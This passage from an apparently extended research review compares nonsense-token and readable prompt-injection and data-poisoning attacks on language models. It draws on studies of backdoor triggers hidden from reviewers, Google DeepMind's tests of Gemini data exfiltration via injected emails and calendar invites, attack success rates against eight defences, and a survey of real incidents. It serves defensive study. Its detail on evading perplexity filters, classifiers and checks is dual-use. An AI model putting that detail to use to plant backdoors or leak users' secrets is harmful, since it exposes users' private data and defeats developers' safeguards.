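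Graf and colleagues got a less encouraging result for the attacker. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on claims favouring one company over another. The claims were formatted with user and assistant labels, with "Q" and "A", or with no labels. Before fine-tuning, all three formats made the largest model favour the chosen company about 18 to 19 percentage points more often. After fine-tuning, the increase was 2.6 points with user and assistant labels, 2.2 with "Q" and "A", and zero without labels.

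Removing the labels therefore doesn't by itself make poisoned data more effective. Graf and colleagues removed them but kept the same question and answer, whereas Hu and colleagues used a different kind of text, prose that explained a rule.

### Small training sets that people may read

Human readers have a better chance of spotting poisoned examples in fine-tuning data, because there is much less of it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and at each size 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time.

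Suppose an attacker plants 90 examples and a reviewer reads 50 at random. The reviewer's chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is about 99% in a set of 1,000 and about 4% in a set of 100,000. The attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples in both cases, so a reviewer is much more likely to come across one in the smaller set.

A reviewer who sees a poisoned example also has to recognise it. An English question with a German answer is easy to spot, as is a detailed answer to a request the model should refuse, so either answer could reveal the attack even if the trigger looked natural. A slightly slanted product review would be harder to recognise, and people are unreliable at spotting altered text.

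Developers don't always read even small training sets. Wallace and colleagues mention that data from users' actions, such as marking an email as spam, may never be checked by hand.

Wallace and colleagues designed their own attack to hide the poison from a defender who had noticed the problem. When 50 planted reviews contained the James Bond title, the model classified unfavourable sentences about the film as favourable 100% of the time. But the defender could find those reviews by searching for the title, so the researchers used an automatic search to replace words until no part of the title remained. The attack still succeeded 49% of the time.

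Hiding the trigger made the planted reviews less natural, and many were no longer fluent English. Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training examples by perplexity and checked the 622 highest, about 9% of the set. They found 18 of the 50 poisoned reviews, roughly four times as many as a random check would find. They missed the other 32, partly because real reviewers also write convoluted sentences.

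Another method looks for training examples that the model represents similarly to the sentences it gets wrong. It found 42 of the 50 after checking 1,555 examples, but the defender has to know the trigger phrase to use it.

### Who sees the output

A poisoned model's output has to look natural only if the attack requires a person to believe it or fail to notice it. A poisoned spam filter outputs a label, which contains no prose to judge. Gibberish output also works if the attacker wants to make a service unusable, although users will complain and the developer may investigate.

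An attacker who wants to change people's opinions needs believable output, such as Graf and colleagues' claims about companies. These claims don't need a trigger, because the attacker wants the model to repeat them to everyone who asks. That makes the behaviour easier for a developer to discover than a backdoor. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models ran the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tests without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on general tests of ability.

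If the agent asks for approval, the user can see the command itself. But downloading and running a script is a common way to install software, so a user who expects an installation step might approve it.

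## Whether gibberish outperforms readable text on recent models

Most direct comparisons between gibberish and readable text so far have used small open models, or chatbots from 2024 and earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, May 2025) compares them on larger commercial models. It tests the same attacks on a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against indirect prompt injection and on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist it. Both are Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper than the Pro ones.

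### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

In each test, a user has had a long conversation with Gemini that includes a secret, such as a passport number, and then asks for a summary of their latest email or of a meeting invitation. An attacker has written that email or invitation and injected text meant to make Gemini pass on the secret by emailing it or writing it into the description of the shared calendar event. The attacker knows what kind of secret to ask for, but not the secret itself or the rest of the conversation.

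Shi and colleagues created 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario, each with its own invented secret. They used some to develop the attacks and 500 others to test them. The attack success rate is the share of those 500 in which Gemini called the right tool with the right secret, not counting conversations where it only printed the command.

Three automated attacks generated the injected text. TAP, adapted from the jailbreak of the same name, uses a language model to rewrite a readable message and keeps the versions that bring Gemini's response closest to the desired tool call, measured by how many characters differ. In Actor-Critic, one model writes readable messages, Gemini supplies the probability that it will make the call, and another model suggests improvements.

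The third attack, Beam Search, begins with a readable demand for the secret and adds random tokens to the end. It keeps tokens that raise the probability of the call and otherwise tries others. The published example is a paragraph of blunt English orders followed by a line of unrelated words and numbers. Shi and colleagues preferred this attack to GCG because in early trials it was more efficient at finding text that worked across different conversations.

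The tests favoured the attacker in several ways. Gemini always retrieved the injected text, and the researchers left out the public version's safeguards. Each attack also produced up to about 20 texts, and the figures are for the best one.

### Results on Gemini 2.0

Shi and colleagues attacked the undefended Gemini 2.0 in twelve scenarios, which combined three kinds of secret, two tools and two text formats. TAP, which produces readable text, had the highest success rate in ten scenarios and averaged 88%. The random-token attack averaged 71%, and Actor-Critic, which also produces readable text, averaged 55%. Random tokens beat Actor-Critic in ten of the twelve scenarios, so readable text did not have a general advantage on this model.

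The results also varied a lot between scenarios. When the attacker wanted a password-reset code and had to write in JSON, a structured data format, random tokens worked much better than TAP with the email tool (86% vs. 12%) but much worse with the calendar tool (10% vs. 100%).

TAP needed the fewest attempts. It found its best texts after 1,080 to 4,860 queries to Gemini, while the random-token attack took 12,519 to 250,375. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful text at under $10 for either attack.

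A much cruder method, which randomly deleted vowels and changed capital letters in a readable command for 100 rounds and kept whatever worked best, also helped. It raised the command's success rate from 4% to 32% of test conversations. People can still read the misspelt result, which resembles the messages Chen and colleagues used against abuse detectors.

### What changed with Gemini 2.5

Google generated thousands of successful attacks, paired each with a response that ignored the injected text and did what the user had asked, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs, which is a form of adversarial training. The examples included misuse of the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show whether the resistance carried over to another tool. The table covers attempts to steal a passport number.

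| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP (readable) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic (readable) | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP (readable) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic (readable) | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

On Gemini 2.5, both readable attacks did far better than the random-token attack. With the calendar tool, the random-token attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to zero, while TAP's fell by only about five percentage points.

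It is less clear why the readable attacks kept working on Gemini 2.5, which was both more capable and adversarially trained. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability is probably part of the reason, because they had noticed on earlier versions that a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to test Gemini 2.5 with and without the adversarial training.

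The readable part of the random-token attack may also have weakened it. TAP and Actor-Critic could switch to a new story, such as urgent server maintenance, whenever the old one failed. The random-token attack had to keep its original demand and could change only the text after it. If training taught Gemini 2.5 to recognise blunt demands, it would have been much harder for the added tokens to make the attack succeed. The published training examples fit this explanation, because they are all readable messages in various styles and none ends in nonsense. A fairer test of gibberish would add random tokens to TAP's best message and measure whether they raised its success rate.

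### What an unsuccessful search can miss

The 0% result means only that the search found no working text. Such text may still exist, because a search can try only a tiny share of the possibilities. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) calculate in *SoK* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different strings of 50 tokens. The longest random-token search that Shi and colleagues report for Gemini 2.0 used about 250,000 queries.

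In one of their own experiments, this search missed strings that worked. When they ran it against Gemini 2.0 with a perplexity filter, its best text succeeded 68% of the time, but a text found by searching without the filter succeeded 98% of the time against the same filtered system. They suspect that a defence can make the search's feedback misleading without removing the weakness.

The random-token attack already had poor feedback to guide its search. It relies on the kind of probability measured in the experiment with deleted vowels, where the probability that Gemini would make the tool call had little correlation with how often it did. TAP uses what Gemini writes instead, so adversarial training might have disrupted the random-token search more than TAP's. The defences StruQ and SecAlign had also looked nearly immune to nonsense strings until Yang and colleagues searched harder.

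Readable attacks can look weak for the same reason. Before attacking Gemini 2.5 directly, Shi and colleagues tried texts they had developed on Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts and five tools that were not in the adversarial training. Success fell from 92% to 18%. TAP then found a calendar attack that worked on Gemini 2.5 94.6% of the time, so the first test alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

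### The perplexity filter and seven other defences

Shi and colleagues tested the perplexity filter on Gemini 2.0, using the calendar tool and a passport number. They set the filter to block 1% of harmless texts, a rate they considered high. The table gives success rates for attacks developed without the filter and for attacks developed with it.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack developed without it | Filter, attack developed with it |
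|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Random tokens | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |

The best attack therefore stayed well above 90%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to TAP and Actor-Critic writing natural language. That explains TAP's result, but not the 97.8% that random tokens achieved against a filter designed to stop them.

Earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 suggest a reason. In those tests, the filter caught 75% of the random-token texts made for Flash and 69% of those made for Pro, but none of the readable ones. Catching three-quarters of the texts helps little if the attacker can use whichever one gets through. If each of ten texts independently has a 25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. To stop this attacker, a defender has to catch nearly every text, as Boreiko and colleagues' adapted strings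 also suggest.

The other seven defences worked in different ways, and readable attacks had a much larger advantage against some than against others. The next table gives each attack's success rate with or without knowledge of the defence, whichever is higher, since an attacker can use the text that works better.

| Defence on Gemini 2.0 | TAP | Actor-Critic | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in Gemini's instructions | 98.4% | 59.8% | 66.6% |
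| Special markers inserted throughout outside text | 82.2% | 82.4% | 64.8% |
| Another model paraphrases outside text | 95.2% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini checks for an attack itself | 26.0% | 54.6% | 66.2% |
| A second model checks the outside text and the response | 37.6% | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| A final warning not to reveal private data | 10.8% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
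| A second model compares the user's request with the response | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A readable attack did best against seven of the eight defences. The gap was largest against paraphrasing, which fits the earlier results on jailbreaks. In the eighth defence, Gemini judged for itself whether an attack was under way. Random tokens got past this check more often than either readable attack, but only when the search took the check into account. When it did not, they succeeded 21% of the time. The search may have found tokens that influenced the check as well as the action, which would give gibberish an advantage against defences that rely on a model's judgement.

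The most effective defence checks whether the proposed action makes sense given the user's request, without examining the injected text. Sending an email containing a passport number, for example, looks wrong when the user asked only for a summary. But Shi and colleagues point out that this check might miss an attack that resembles the request, such as redirecting emails the user had asked Gemini to forward.

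Adding the final warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. In practice, the warning could also stop users from sharing private data with people they trust. Shi and colleagues add that it may work better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one tool call, than against a longer attack.

### People, language models and gradients

Researchers expected calculated strings to outperform readable text partly because of their experience with images, where a simple program using gradients found attacks better than any person could. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that this has not carried over to language models. Text can't be adjusted as finely as pixels, and a small change in wording can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. The search is also slow, with the standard version of GCG making 256,000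 queries to find a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues say that people experienced in writing attacks routinely do better than the automated methods.

In October 2025, they published attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They had four kinds of attacker to choose from:

- a gradient search, which typically produces nonsense strings
- a language model that they trained through trial and error to write better attacks
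- a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition

The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they faced, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

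Results against RPO, a defence that adds a specially optimised prompt to stop a model from giving harmful answers, allow a fairly direct comparison. The trained language model got past RPO 98% of the time, and the gradient search 96%. The language model's published example is a readable request for help with a spy thriller. Gibberish therefore did about as well as readable text when the search succeeded. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend the other three.

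People and automated attacks can be compared more loosely on two other defences. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate the user's instructions from outside material, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The search that used a language model succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and people produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The human results are counts rather than rates, so they don't show whether people did better than the search. The published text that beat Prompt Sandwiching imitates a company access policy and presents the attacker's action as a step the agent must complete before the user's task. It resembles the social engineering that OpenAI describes in real attacks.

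Nasr and colleagues picked whichever of the four methods they expected to work best on each defence, and gave the attackers a lot of computing power. They did not set out to rank the methods or measure how hard each defence was to break. Their results are strong evidence that readable attacks can defeat defences that looked secure, but weaker evidence that gibberish would have failed.

### Reusing strings on closed models

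The random-token attack on Gemini needed probabilities that a company may not give to outsiders. Shi and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes estimate them indirectly, and cite researchers who did so by misusing a fine-tuning service for closed models. Otherwise, attackers have to rely on transfer from an open model.

Shi and colleagues developed attacks on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and ran them through defences for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The perplexity filter caught 90% of the transferred random-token texts, compared with 68% of those made on Gemini itself. A classifier that judged the content caught 47% of the transferred texts and 96% of the others. Which kind is harder to detect therefore depends on the defence. These figures count every text, whether or not it would have fooled Gemini, so they don't show how often transferred texts succeed.

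Evidence from other closed models is mixed. Fu and colleagues' strings transferred to LeChat and ChatGLM in 2024, but the ready-made GCG suffixes that Zhu and colleagues tried in 2026 almost never got past Anthropic's classifier. UK AISI's February 2026 attack did get past it, but didn't rely on transfer.

Readable attacks can also lose much of their strength in transfer. The fall from 92% to 18% between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 happened within one family of models, and many of the texts were probably readable. Shi and colleagues did not report the fall separately for each attack, so it doesn't show whether gibberish or readable text transfers better.

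The overall attack success rates that developers publish have the same drawback. Anthropic's 1% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, for instance, does not separate readable attacks from unreadable ones. Separate rates, with the same number of attempts allowed for each, would be more useful here.

### Nonsense strings in the PIAtlas survey

PIAtlas, a survey of prompt injection by Damianakis and Psounis (October 2026), sorts attacks by how the attacker constructs the text, using six broad classes and 34 techniques. One technique is the "non-semantic sequence", a string with no readable meaning that steers the model towards compliance. An automatic search usually produces these strings, but the technique also includes "glitch" tokens, which are already known to make a model behave oddly.

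The survey classifies attacks by their wording, regardless of how they were found. A meaningless string produced by a gradient search counts as a non-semantic sequence, and a persuasive email produced by an automatic search counts as social engineering. This avoids the common confusion of optimised text with gibberish. Automatic searches can now produce readable text, such as the spy-thriller request and TAP's messages to Gemini.

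Damianakis and Psounis also classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. None involved a non-semantic sequence. In one, researchers hid a command for Anthropic's computer-using agent with Base64 and a letter-substitution cipher. A variant of another used invisible characters. Both messages were readable once revealed. Another incident, EchoLeak, was an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. It got past Microsoft's classifier because its instructions were written as routine steps for the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

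Security researchers found and reported most of these weaknesses, so the list is better evidence of what works in a demonstration than of what criminals use. Damianakis and Psounis also acknowledge that it is small and skewed towards systems connected to tools. Still, the researchers were free to use nonsense strings, and plain language was evidently enough.

One comparison in the survey could give the opposite impression. Obfuscation, a class that includes non-semantic sequences, appears in 5.4% of attack templates from 13 research benchmarks, but in 68.7% of a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition where people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences. Checking some of the labels by hand lowered the second figure to about 63%.

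But obfuscation also covers misspelling, encoding, foreign languages, split-up commands, irrelevant padding, code-like wording and rephrasing. The figures therefore show that people facing a defence often disguised their instructions, but they don't show that people turned to nonsense. All 34 techniques, including non-semantic sequences, occur somewhere in the two collections, so at least one of the labelled attacks did contain such a sequence. The competition figure also counts attempts, and only about 1.4% of the distinct entries succeeded.

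The survey briefly describes tests on models much newer than Gemini 2.5. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to repeatedly adapt existing injections against GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the open model Qwen 3.8 27B. The attacker knew the user's task and succeeded at least once on a high proportion of tasks. They describe these results as preliminary and give no exact rates or breakdown by technique. The tests suggest that recent models are still vulnerable to a persistent attacker, but they don't show whether nonsense strings would do better or worse than readable text.

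The results on Gemini may not be a reliable guide to those models either. Damianakis and Psounis cite a large public competition from 2026 in which an agent's weaknesses depended more on its model's family and training than on how capable the model was. A developer would therefore have to test a particular model to know whether gibberish threatens it.
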